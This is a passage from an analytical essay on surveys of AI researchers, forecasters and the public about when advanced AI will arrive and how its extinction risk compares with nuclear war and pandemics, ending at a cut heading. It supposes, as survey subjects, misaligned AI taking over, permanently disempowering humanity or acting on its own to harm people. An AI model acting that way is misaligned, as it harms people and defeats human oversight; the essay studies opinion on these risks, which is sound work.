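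However, the median could be lower for everyone invited even if the people who didn't respond differed only modestly from those who did. Of the 15% who responded, 58% gave at least 5%, so the overall median would stay at 5% only if at least about 49% of the others, nine percentage points fewer, would have said the same. How much lower it could be is unknown. Non-response could plausibly have raised a true median of 2% or 3% to 5%, but probably not one near zero.

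Questions that give extinction as an example may also steer people towards that answer. AI Impacts notes that four wordings produced similar medians, but all four mention extinction, so the comparison can't show the effect of mentioning it. AI Impacts has a better answer to the worry that people who write 5% really mean something tiny, as the public did in the survey run alongside the 2022 tournament. Someone who believed the chance was 0.0001% and wanted a round number would write 0 or 1, not 5.

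### How far the dates moved between surveys

Respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey, and by 2047 in the 2023 survey, fourteen months later. Between the last two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The organisers also recruited from four more conferences and journals, but this had no notable effect on the answers. The 2023 survey used two question formats, and even the one that produced later dates gave an earlier date than the combined forecast of 2022.

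Researchers changed their forecasts for particular abilities much less. Of 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, 21 were forecast earlier and 11 later, and the average shift was one year. The forecast for when machines can do everything moved thirteen years, which is odd when those for individual tasks moved only one. That longer-range forecast probably reflects a general mood about AI more than a calculation from the forecasts for individual tasks.

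Some estimates have also moved later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which newly contacted researchers gave 2060 for human-level machine intelligence, almost the same date as in 2016. But among people who had also answered in 2016, the combined date slipped fourteen years, from 2062 to 2076, shortly before their field sped up. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that the 2019 survey reworded many questions. A member of the 2019 team replied, in the discussion of *2022 AI expert survey results*, that the people they contacted again had received exactly the same question as before.

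The big shift in forecasts in 2023 mattered less for the crossover date than the headlines suggested. The 10% date for HLMI moved only from 2029 to 2027. The 10% date for the full automation of labour was later in 2023 than in 2016, although the 50% date was earlier.

AI Impacts has since published the 2024 round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

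### Forecasts made in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. In April and May 2026 it asked them about AGI, defined as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The superforecasters' median is 2047.

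The condition attached to these estimates is easy to overlook. Multiplying the medians, which is crude, gives a 20% chance of arrival by 2039, 40% by 2050, and 50% only in the late 2050s. Even on this slow timeline, AI overtakes the rival risk fairly soon in the illustrative figures. A 20% chance of arrival by 2039 and a 5% risk if it arrives give a 1% risk overall, compared with about 0.4% for the rival.

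The panel then estimated the risk under two scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years.

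| AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by five over the longer periods and by more than twelve before 2030. Forecasters on both sides explained that fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about 67% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI, more than to all other threats combined. In the slow scenario, the share was about 30%. AI may or may not be the largest single threat in that case, because the other 70% is divided among several threats.

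The panel's view of how likely the rapid scenario is remains less clear than early reports suggested. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reported that the average expert gave it a 23% chance. But the question asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would choose that scenario in 2030. A panellist could expect 23% to choose it and still be almost sure that it won't happen. After readers objected, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its reports, including *Introducing LEAP*.

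Metaculus users expect AGI much sooner. According to *AGI Timelines* (2026), their median estimate fell from 2060 in 2020 to 2031 in February 2026, when they gave a 25% chance of AGI arriving before about 2027. FutureSearch (2026) found that most well-known forecasters moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Metaculus and several of the forecasters then moved their dates later during 2025, and that everyone who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

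The AI Futures Project forecasts a nearer milestone, the automated coder, an AI so good that a leading company would sooner lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) sets out a simple way to date it. Let the uplift be the factor by which AI speeds up programmers today. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, puts it at 2, thinks that the uplift minus one doubles every five months, and expects an automated coder when the uplift reaches 20. The uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes

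5 × log₂(19/1) ≈ 21 months,

or until the first half of 2028. If today's uplift is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers roughly the lowest plausible value, the same sum gives 44 months. A disagreement over how much AI helps programmers now therefore shifts the date by about two years.

The project's forecasters don't treat these calculations as precise. One thought the full model was overconfident and lowered its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. That forecaster's median is before 2030, but they still see a 20% chance that an automated coder won't arrive by the end of 2034. All these forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they would be too early if governments slowed it down. The project separately forecasts a later milestone, AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything.

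Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics. Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

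Erdil's view shows how little a median can reveal. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. If the conditional risk is 5%, the overall risk is 1% over roughly two years, about fifteen times the rival risk. Erdil has not endorsed the 5% figure, but anyone who combined it with Erdil's dates would already rank AI first.

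The table sets the 50% dates side by side. The definitions differ, so the last column is only a rough guide.

| Who answered | When | What they forecast | 50% date | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel's interviewees | 2011–12 | Human-level AI | 2035 | about 23 |
| Müller and Bostrom's respondents | 2012–13 | AI that can do most jobs | 2040–50 | about 27–38 |
| AI Impacts respondents | 2016 | HLMI | 2061 | 45 |
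| New respondents to the 2019 survey | 2019 | Human-level AI | 2060 | 41 |
| Metaculus users | 2020 | AGI | 2060 | 40 |
| AI Impacts respondents | 2022 | HLMI | 2060 | 38 |
| AI Impacts respondents | 2023 | HLMI | 2047 | 24 |
| Metaculus users | February 2026 | AGI | 2031 | 5 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | spring 2026 | AGI, if before 2100 | 2050 | 24 |

The 2026 expert panel puts advanced AI about as many years away as AI researchers did in 2023, even though the panel's definition leaves out physical work. This may be partly because the definition requires most of the panel to agree that AGI has arrived, which experts may argue about for years.

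Some specialists have also become more worried. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who now sees a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI irreversibly "in the very near term". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% preferred slower progress and 38% preferred faster progress. The two surveys used different questions and respondents, so the size of the change is uncertain.

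### The dates compared with events

It is too early to judge the forecasts that advanced AI will arrive around 2060. But the same experts also gave dates for smaller steps, and some of those steps have already happened.

Mathematics is the clearest case. In 2023, AI Impacts' respondents thought AI was 22 years from proving theorems fit for the top mathematics journals and 27 years from solving long-standing problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems. When the same respondents named the jobs machines would take over last, more chose computing and mathematics than any other field.

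The Forecasting Research Institute's panel did somewhat better. Bazir reports in *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* that the panel in 2025 gave a 20% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or help substantially, by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. Wladawsky-Berger reports that the most sceptical quarter of the experts put the 2040 figure at 30% and the least sceptical quarter put it at 81%. Events with a 20% chance happen about one time in five, so one early proof does not discredit the panel.

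But the panel's other misses were also underestimates of AI progress. Late in 2025, AI beat most of the panel's near-term forecasts on hard tests, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. In spring 2026 the panel predicted the length of software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a model from Anthropic, about double the figure when the survey opened. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament also underestimated AI on the questions that have been resolved.

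Forecasters with very short timelines have expected faster progress than has occurred. The AI Futures Project estimates that progress has run at about 70% to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, the scenario it published in 2025. It also expected China to have merged its AI projects by mid-2026, which does not seem to have happened. So far, the forecasts of around 2060 look too late and the most aggressive scenarios somewhat too early.

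Early success in mathematics does not imply that other abilities will also arrive early, because computers can check proofs, which makes mathematics unusually easy to practise and grade. HLMI also requires machines to do physical tasks such as wiring a new house, which respondents in 2023 put 17 years away, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is almost no evidence of when they will manage that. Such a proof matters more to someone who fears a machine that excels at research and planning, since that machine might be dangerous even if it could not do physical work itself.

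The early milestones also do not show that advanced AI will be catastrophic. They concern what AI can do, while conditional risk depends on what it would do and whether people could stop it. Survey respondents' estimates of conditional risk cannot yet be tested because HLMI does not exist.

Earlier expected dates can still raise AI's rank even if opinions about its danger don't change. AI Impacts' median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both 2016 and 2023, but the period within which HLMI had even odds of arriving fell from 45 years to 24. Multiplying the 5% by those even odds and spreading the result evenly over each period gives an implied risk that rises from about 0.06% a year to 0.10%. If faster progress also leaves less time to prepare, as the panel's forecasters argued, the conditional risk should have risen too, and the true increase would be larger.

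## Surveys of the general public

In polls about possible causes of human extinction, the general public puts AI well below nuclear war, though the size of the gap depends mostly on the form of the question. *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes an April 2023 YouGov poll that asked 1,000 American adults about nine threats, one at a time. Two thirds were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, and 46% about AI doing so. The same month, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 American adults for the single most likely cause of extinction. Nuclear war got 42% and AI got 4%, less than any of the other four named threats.

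The table compares these two polls with others that used different formats.

| What people had to do | Country and date | Nuclear war or weapons | AI | Nuclear figure divided by AI figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the single most likely cause | US, April 2023 | 42% | 4% | 10.5 |
| Name three causes without a list | Britain, summer 2024 | 42% | 9% | 4.7 |
| Pick up to three from a list | US, September 2025 | 51% | 12% | 4.3 |
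| Pick up to three from a list | US, August 2025 | 55% | 16% | 3.4 |
| Pick up to three from a list | Britain, 2023 | 55% | 17% | 3.2 |
| Rate concern about each threat separately | US, April 2023 | 66% | 46% | 1.4 |

Public concern about AI appears lowest when surveys let people name only one threat, because few people put AI first. It comes closest to concern about nuclear war when people can name as many threats as they like.

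### Picking from a list

The best-known comparison comes from a 2023 YouGov poll that asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. According to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase*, 55% chose nuclear war, 38% climate change, 29% pandemics and 17% AI. When YouGov asked Britons again in January 2025, about two thirds chose nuclear war, according to *UK Public Opinion says Nuclear War is Biggest Threat of Extinction*, published by London CND, a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons.

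The American results for AI are similar but more recent. In the August 2025 poll by YouGov (2025), AI got 16%, behind asteroids at 22%. A month later AI got 12%, a fall about as large as chance would plausibly produce.

The three-pick limit explains only part of AI's low score. Excluding "don't know" answers, the August percentages add up to 208%, or about 2.3 picks for each person who named something. At least a third of those people must therefore have used fewer than three picks, and most of them evidently didn't choose AI even though they could have added it.

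The limit may still affect comparisons between groups. In August 2025, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats picked AI. Only 12% of Republicans picked climate change, compared with 56% of Democrats, so AI ranked above climate change among Republicans. But when pollsters ask about AI alone, the left is usually more worried. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned in September 2026. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

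Some of this reversal may be a real change, since the polls are a year apart and liberals have become more worried over time. However, Rethink Priorities found a similar pattern in Britain, where voters for the right-wing Reform UK tended to be the most likely to name AI. It suggested that these voters were much less likely to name climate change, and so were more likely to name a less obvious threat. A group can apparently rank AI higher just because it worries less about something else.

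News can also change the ranking quickly. In January 2022, nuclear war and climate change were almost level in Britain, at 43% and 42% (YouGov, 2022). Russia invaded Ukraine within weeks, and when YouGov repeated the question, nuclear war had risen to 61% while the other causes had hardly moved. That 18-point rise in a few weeks is larger than AI's share in any of these polls.

### Naming threats without a list

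Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults its unprompted question about causes of extinction between 31 July and 2 August 2024. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked the categories by hand. Climate change was mentioned most often (58%), followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42%), pandemics (37%) and cosmic events such as asteroids (25%). AI was mentioned by 9%, just behind natural disasters.

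As on LessWrong, which risk ranks first depends on how the risks are grouped. When Rethink Priorities combined weapons of mass destruction with war in general, and climate change with other environmental problems, war came first, mentioned by 75% of people, compared with 65% for environmental problems.

The Existential Risk Observatory had earlier asked Americans and Dutch people for the three most likely causes of extinction by 2100. About 7% of the Americans and 11% of the Dutch named AI. The difference is weak evidence that the Dutch worry more, because these samples were much smaller than the British one and the Observatory did not weight them to match each country's population.

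Giving people a list seems to raise the percentage choosing AI more than the percentage choosing other threats. About 17% of Britons picked AI from YouGov's list, compared with the 9% who named it without one. For climate change, the figure was lower with a list (38%) than without one (58%). AI did worse in the unprompted survey even though about nine in ten respondents filled all three spaces, while YouGov's respondents seem to have picked about two threats each. Rethink Priorities suggested that AI may not occur to people until they see it on a list, or that they may think of it but worry that it sounds silly. The surveys were also a year apart, so opinion may have changed.

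If people forget about AI, the 9% measures how much attention AI gets, and the 17% is probably the better guide to what they believe. If people censor themselves, even an anonymous online survey understates how many rank AI among the top three.

### A median of 15% and a most common answer of 1%

Rethink Priorities has also asked Americans how likely AI is to cause human extinction before 2100. The median answer was about 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%.

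The most common answer in a survey can be 1% while the median is 15% if the low answers are bunched together and the high ones are spread out. Suppose eleven people answer 1, 1, 1, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 50, 60 and 90%. The most common answer is 1%, because three people gave it and every other answer was given only once. The median is 15%, because five answers are lower and five are higher. The headlines "The typical American thinks the risk is 1%" and "Half of Americans think the risk is at least 15%" could therefore describe the same survey.

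The 15% is three times the 5% median from AI researchers, whose question also covered outcomes other than extinction, and more than four times Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. But a person's ranking depends on their own estimates for the other threats, and someone who gives AI 15% may well give nuclear war 30%, because the public tends to think many threats are likely to cause extinction. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 70% of Americans thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, 62% thought the same of an act of God, and 36% of a worldwide inability to have children.

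In the survey run alongside the 2022 forecasting tournament, respondents gave much lower estimates when asked for odds instead of percentages. Many members of the public may therefore not have a settled probability in mind.

### Polls about AI alone

Three American polls published in September 2026 asked about harm from AI without asking about other threats.

The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico on 13–15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that another 22% saw a very small risk or none. The "almost certain" answer is hard to interpret because a person can be almost certain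 that AI will be powerful enough to destroy humanity without expecting it to do so.

Most Americans also worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026). This question is closer to unfriendly AI than Politico's because it separates what a machine does by itself from what people do with it. But an AI agent could harm people by emptying their bank accounts, so someone can share this worry without fearing human extinction.

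The highest of these figures, 73%, comes from a Quinnipiac University Poll published on 30 September. In it, 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Asked to choose which worried them more, 52% picked humans using AI to do harm and 33% picked autonomous agents. The 52% may also have worried about autonomous agents, but the answers suggest that many of the 73% were thinking at least partly about misuse, so the figure does not measure how many Americans fear unfriendly AI.

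In the spring, only 45% of respondents to YouGov (2026) were concerned that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". That stronger wording probably explains much of the 28-point gap, and news may explain some of it. In September, a researcher left Anthropic and accused the company of "gambling with our lives", and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for American companies to slow down together. But Quinnipiac also found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. The September news doesn't seem to have changed people's general view of AI much, though it could have had more effect on their views about extinction.

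Another comparison suggests that such answers are unstable. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that early in 2026, 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. Because AI is a technology, this figure should be at least as high as the 45% for AI. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it is in the same direction as the effect of naming a specific cause in YouGov's 2023 poll.

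### Why high concern is not a high rank

In the 2023 poll, 46% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity. This figure needs to be compared with those for other threats, because respondents could easily say they were "somewhat concerned" about one threat without being less concerned about another. One in ten were concerned about all nine threats, and 17% about none. Concern about AI was well above that for the far-fetched threats of alien invasion (25%) and infertility (31%), but below that for nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change.

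People also rank extinction low among the dangers of AI. In spring 2026, YouGov listed fifteen other possible harms from AI, and each respondent rated ten of them. The table shows some of the results beside those for extinction.

| Possible result of AI | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading video and audio fakes | 63% | 18% |
| Less human oversight of decisions | 57% | 23% |
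| Loss of personal privacy | 54% | 27% |
| Replacement of human jobs | 45% | 31% |
| Creation of harmful weapons | 44% | 28% |
| Reinforcement of social biases | 37% | 28% |
| End of the human race | 18% | 27% |

At least twice as many people were very concerned about each of the fifteen other harms as about extinction. This is reasonable, since fakes are already common, while extinction is uncertain and perhaps distant. But it means that a poll about worry over AI in general is weak evidence of whether people fear for humanity's survival.

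*Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that fear of AI outranked fear of a loved one becoming seriously ill in the October 2026 Chapman University Survey of American Fears, an annual poll. The high-ranking fears were that AI would harm the political process (third) and the economy (seventh). Neither is a fear of extinction or even of death, so the result is easy to misread. Corrupt government officials and American involvement in another world war both ranked above the fears about AI.

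Expecting extinction does not necessarily make AI a political priority either. In The Argument's June 2026 poll, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, but only roughly one in fourteen of them, or about 2% of all voters, also put AI among their two most important issues. About one in eighteen of the other voters did the same. Rounding makes both fractions uncertain, but expecting extinction seems to have made very little difference to voters' priorities. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives.

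People can also want precautions against a threat they rank low. YouGov found in 2022 that only 16% of Britons picked the death of the bees as a likely cause of extinction, but 72% wanted the government to prepare for it. Polls that show wide support for AI safety rules, such as the Quinnipiac poll in which 86% wanted companies to meet independent standards, are therefore poor evidence of where the public ranks AI among threats to life.

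### When the public expects AI to surpass people

Pollsters ask the public whether AI will surpass people much more often than they ask when. In spring 2026, YouGov found that 10% of Americans thought AI was already more intelligent than people, 20% thought it very likely to become so eventually and 24% somewhat likely. Another 27% thought it unlikely, and 19% were not sure. "Eventually" could mean 2030 or 2300, so these answers can't provide a timeline or a crossover date. Our World in Data describes a regular YouGov survey that has the same limitation because it asks Americans whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence.

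The same spring poll came closer to asking about timing when it asked how AI compared with professionals in 22 abilities now and how it would compare in ten years. People expected little change. For creating software, 34% thought AI was already better than professionals, and 37% thought it would be in a decade. For scientific research, the figures were 26% and 28%. The largest increase was for diagnosing medical conditions, from 22% to 31%.

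Some respondents may have filled in the second list much like the first without much thought. But if the answers are roughly right, most Americans do not expect AI to become much more capable within ten years. The expert panel described earlier gave AGI about a 20% chance by 2039, and many other forecasters expect it sooner. Public concern about AI is therefore unlikely to come mainly from a belief that machines will soon outperform experts at everything.

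In its April 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% of Americans thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% thought so within fifty. About 13% of adults, then, seemed to think it would become that likely only after the first decade. This fits the idea that AI is a threat for later in the century, but the chance of extinction from any threat is higher over a longer period. Without answers to the same two questions about nuclear war or pandemics, we can't tell whether these people expected AI to overtake the other threats, or when.

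### Has public concern risen?

The figures of 46% in April 2023 and 73% in September 2026 are poor evidence of a rise because they come from different questions, and the change in question could explain the gap even if opinion stayed the same.

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will end the human race. The April 2023 poll asked about AI alongside eight other threats, so the trend is better measured from 20 November 2023, when YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults about AI alone and found 43% concerned. A year later, 36% of 1,110 adults were concerned, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*. Concern rose between March and June 2025 (YouGov, 2025) and stood at 45% in spring 2026.

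Concern about extinction fell and then recovered, and by spring 2026 it was not clearly higher than in 2023. The rise from 36% in late 2024 to 45% in spring 2026 is too large to be chance, but the difference between 43% in 2023 and 45% in spring 2026 could be chance. The share who were very concerned was 18% in both November 2023 and spring 2026. Whether concern appears to have risen sharply or hardly at all therefore depends on whether the comparison starts in late 2024 or in 2023.

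The national figure may have passed its 2023 level since then. Between 2023 and September 2026, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. If liberals make up about a quarter of adults and concern among everyone else stayed the same, this would raise the national figure by about five percentage points.

Other repeated questions show a clearer rise in worry about AI, but none concern survival. They come from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), Gallup (2026) and the trend tables of Quinnipiac University Poll (2026).

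| Repeated question (US) | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | – | 43% | 36% | – | 45% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% | – | – | – | 52% |
| Think AI does more harm than good (ages 18–29) | – | 30% | 27% | 36% | 47% |
| Concerned that AI may make their own job obsolete (employed adults) | – | 24% | – | 21% | 30% |

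Three of the four questions have a low point in 2024 or 2025, which makes it more likely that the dip in concern about extinction was real. Pew Research Center found that concern about AI rose mainly between 2021 and 2023 among people aged 30 and over, but continued to rise after that among younger adults. Gallup's figures also suggest a continuing rise among young adults.

Repeated polls can show whether AI has moved up the public's ranking only if they also ask about other threats. In Britain, the share who picked AI as a likely cause of extinction was 5% in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% in 2023. Nuclear war led in 2016 with 38%, according to YouGov's *Nearly four in ten people*, and still led in 2023, when AI was about level with the death of the bees and behind asteroids. Britons were no more likely in 2023 than the year before to expect an extinction event, so the rise seems to reflect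 a change in which causes they thought plausible rather than a greater fear of extinction.

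## Whether people who expect AI sooner also rank it higher

In February 2026, leading figures in AI safety and the wider study of existential risk answered a survey before a private meeting, the 2026 Summit on Existential Security. Fifty-nine of them let the organisers publish their answers. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033 and a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The survey defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to put the risk higher, but the correlation between the year and the risk was weak, at −0.25 (0 means no link, and −1 means that the risk falls in an exact straight line as the date gets later).

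The square of the correlation is 0.0625, which means that a straight-line fit to people's AGI dates accounts for about 6% of the variation in their risk estimates. The risk estimates had a standard deviation of 24.2 percentage points. Predicting each person's estimate from their AGI date would reduce the typical error only slightly, to about 23.4 points. With only 59 people, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.48 and zero.

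The link may be weak partly because the respondents nearly agreed about timing. Half of their dates fell between 2031 and 2036, and the latest was 2045, so differences in timing can't explain much of the spread in their risk estimates, which ran from 5% to 95%. The 2100 deadline also makes little difference to this group. If AGI were equally dangerous whenever it arrived, someone expecting it in 2031 and someone expecting it in 2045 should give almost the same risk by 2100, since both presumably think it will almost certainly exist by then. Any link in this group has to come from something else, such as a belief that a later arrival would be safer.

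The survey asked about extinction or disempowerment from any cause, so it does not directly show where AI ranked. One respondent put most of their probability on indirect effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. But timing probably made little difference to AI's rank in this group. If a person combined the lowest risk estimate, 5%, with the latest date, 2045, and all of that 5% came from AI, the risk from AI by 2045 would be about 2.5%, compared with 0.6% for the rival risk in the earlier worked example. AI would rank lower than that rival only if it accounted for less than about a quarter of the person's total.

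### What the leaders wanted more resources for

The organisers also asked whether people working on existential risk should direct more or fewer resources to particular problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Takeover by misaligned AI, the problem closest to unfriendly AI, scored −0.14 on average. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources for it, while those who expected AGI later leaned clearly towards fewer. People using AI to seize power, for instance to set up a permanent authoritarian state, scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for it.

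It is odd that such a worried group voted, even slightly, for less work on misaligned AI, but the question's wording probably explains some of this. One critic pointed out that some people would have answered as though every budget could grow, while others would have assumed a fixed total and had to mark something down to be consistent. One respondent also reported answering mainly by how neglected each problem seemed. A low score may therefore mean that a problem already gets a lot of attention, so it is weak evidence that the respondent thinks the problem is minor.

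The same critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular set of ideas, and had given them memos by some of the best-known people in that circle before polling them. The memos promoted work on AI-enabled seizures of power, which then ranked highest in the poll. The critic guessed that the guests represented about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety. Another reader listed five schools of thought outside the circle, and an attendee judged that about half of them were decently represented.

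One of the organisers accepted that the guests were a selected group but thought the memos had less influence than the critic suggested. Attendees' votes soon determined which memos appeared first, and many people had probably filled in the survey before reading them, though the organiser did not have full data on this. Disagreements over resources already existed and were part of the reason for the survey.

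These objections weaken the group's averages more than the comparison between people with early and late dates, because everyone had access to the same memos and answered the same question. The objections could explain the difference between those two groups only if, for example, people with late dates were more likely to assume a fixed budget.

Selection can also distort the correlation. People seldom become leaders in AI safety if they think advanced AI is both distant and fairly safe. Someone who expects it late probably has to be more worried to join the field than someone who expects it soon. The field would then contain few people with late dates and low risk estimates, and their scarcity would weaken the measured correlation. The correlation among people in general could therefore be stronger than −0.25.

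### An earlier survey that dated the catastrophe

An October 2022 survey of people interested in AI risk covered when an AI catastrophe might happen and how likely it was. Most respondents came from the blog Astral Codex Ten, and the rest from the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong. Of the 42 who took part, 37 allowed publication of their answers, and 11 of those called themselves experts or marginal experts. The median date for a catastrophe was 2054 for everyone and 2045 for the experts. The experts also thought a catastrophe more likely, giving it an average chance of 52% if AI was invented, compared with 42% for the whole group.

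This fits the idea that people who expect AI sooner are more worried, but the dates are for a catastrophe, not for AI's arrival. The organiser derived them from the probability and time that respondents gave for each step in a model of AI risk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. At one step, harm from AI grows until AI has permanently disempowered all of humanity. The median time for this step was one year among the experts and 6.5 years among the other respondents. A good part of the difference in catastrophe dates may therefore reflect what people expected AI to do after it arrived.

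The steps also implied a much lower risk than the direct question did, at 22% for everyone and 29% for the experts. The experts gave higher estimates by both methods, but there were only 11 of them, so a few unusual people could have produced the difference.

Twenty-two respondents gave a year by which AI would stop being a risk because researchers had made it safe. Their median was 2066, twelve years after the median date for a catastrophe. For people who think this way, the date of AGI matters less than whether researchers make it safe first. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 could feel fairly calm if they thought the safety problem would be solved by 2030.

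### One person's risk at different dates

Comparing different people's risk estimates mixes the effect of timing with everything else they disagree about. Asking one person to estimate the risk under several arrival dates avoids this. The forecaster elifland (2022) gave such estimates in *Forecasting thread*.

| When AGI arrives | Chance that it arrives then | Chance of existential catastrophe if it does |
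|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% |
| 2025–2030 | 8% | 60% |
| 2030–2040 | 28% | 55% |
| 2040–2060 | 25% | 50% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives an overall risk of about 50%. A delay from the late 2020s until after 2060 lowers the conditional risk from 60% to 45%. This forecaster concluded that timelines matter "a fair bit but not an overwhelming amount".

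In about 10% of possible futures, elifland thought, making AI safe would be fairly easy and timing would hardly matter. In another 20%, people would succeed mainly through hard technical work, and this is where extra years would help most. In a further 20%, they would succeed with a lot of help from governments and from coordination between developers. elifland was less sure that delay would help in that case, because the developers leading the race later might care less about safety.

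On these estimates, moving AGI from 2031 to 2036 lowers the risk by only about three percentage points. If all 59 leaders in the 2026 survey had adjusted their risk estimates for timing by this much, but from very different starting levels of worry, the correlation between date and risk would have been roughly −0.1. The actual correlation was somewhat stronger, at −0.25, but with so few respondents, the difference could be due to chance.

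Other forecasters' estimates depend much more on timing. The Forecasting Research Institute panel's estimate of catastrophe by 2100 rose fivefold when it assumed rapid progress. The contrast arises partly because every row of elifland's table is conditional on AGI arriving, whereas in the panel's slow scenario it might not arrive this century.

*Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* notes that superforecasters in 2022 put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.225%, and at 1% when they assumed AGI by 2070. These estimates are consistent only if they put the chance of AGI by 2070 below about 23%, because a larger chance multiplied by 1% would exceed 0.225%. Yet their median date for advanced AI was 2060. The definitions of AI differed, and a group's median estimates need not be consistent with each other, but the mismatch suggests that people don't calculate their risk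 estimates from their timelines.

### Groups that expect AI sooner

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would achieve an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. A few weeks later, it asked for the chance that, by 2050, an event caused by AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70%, experts 62% and the public 35%. The groups that expected AI to improve sooner also thought such an event more likely.

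But the pattern does not hold for extinction. In Rethink Priorities' American poll, the median respondent gave a 15% chance that AI would cause extinction before 2100, about forty times the superforecasters' 0.38% in 2022, even though the public seems to expect slower progress. Perhaps an accident that kills 50 people requires little more than widespread use of AI, so a forecast of one depends heavily on how soon the forecaster expects that use. Extinction depends much more on what a very capable AI would do, and people can disagree about that regardless of when they expect one.

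### Agreement on arrival, disagreement about what follows

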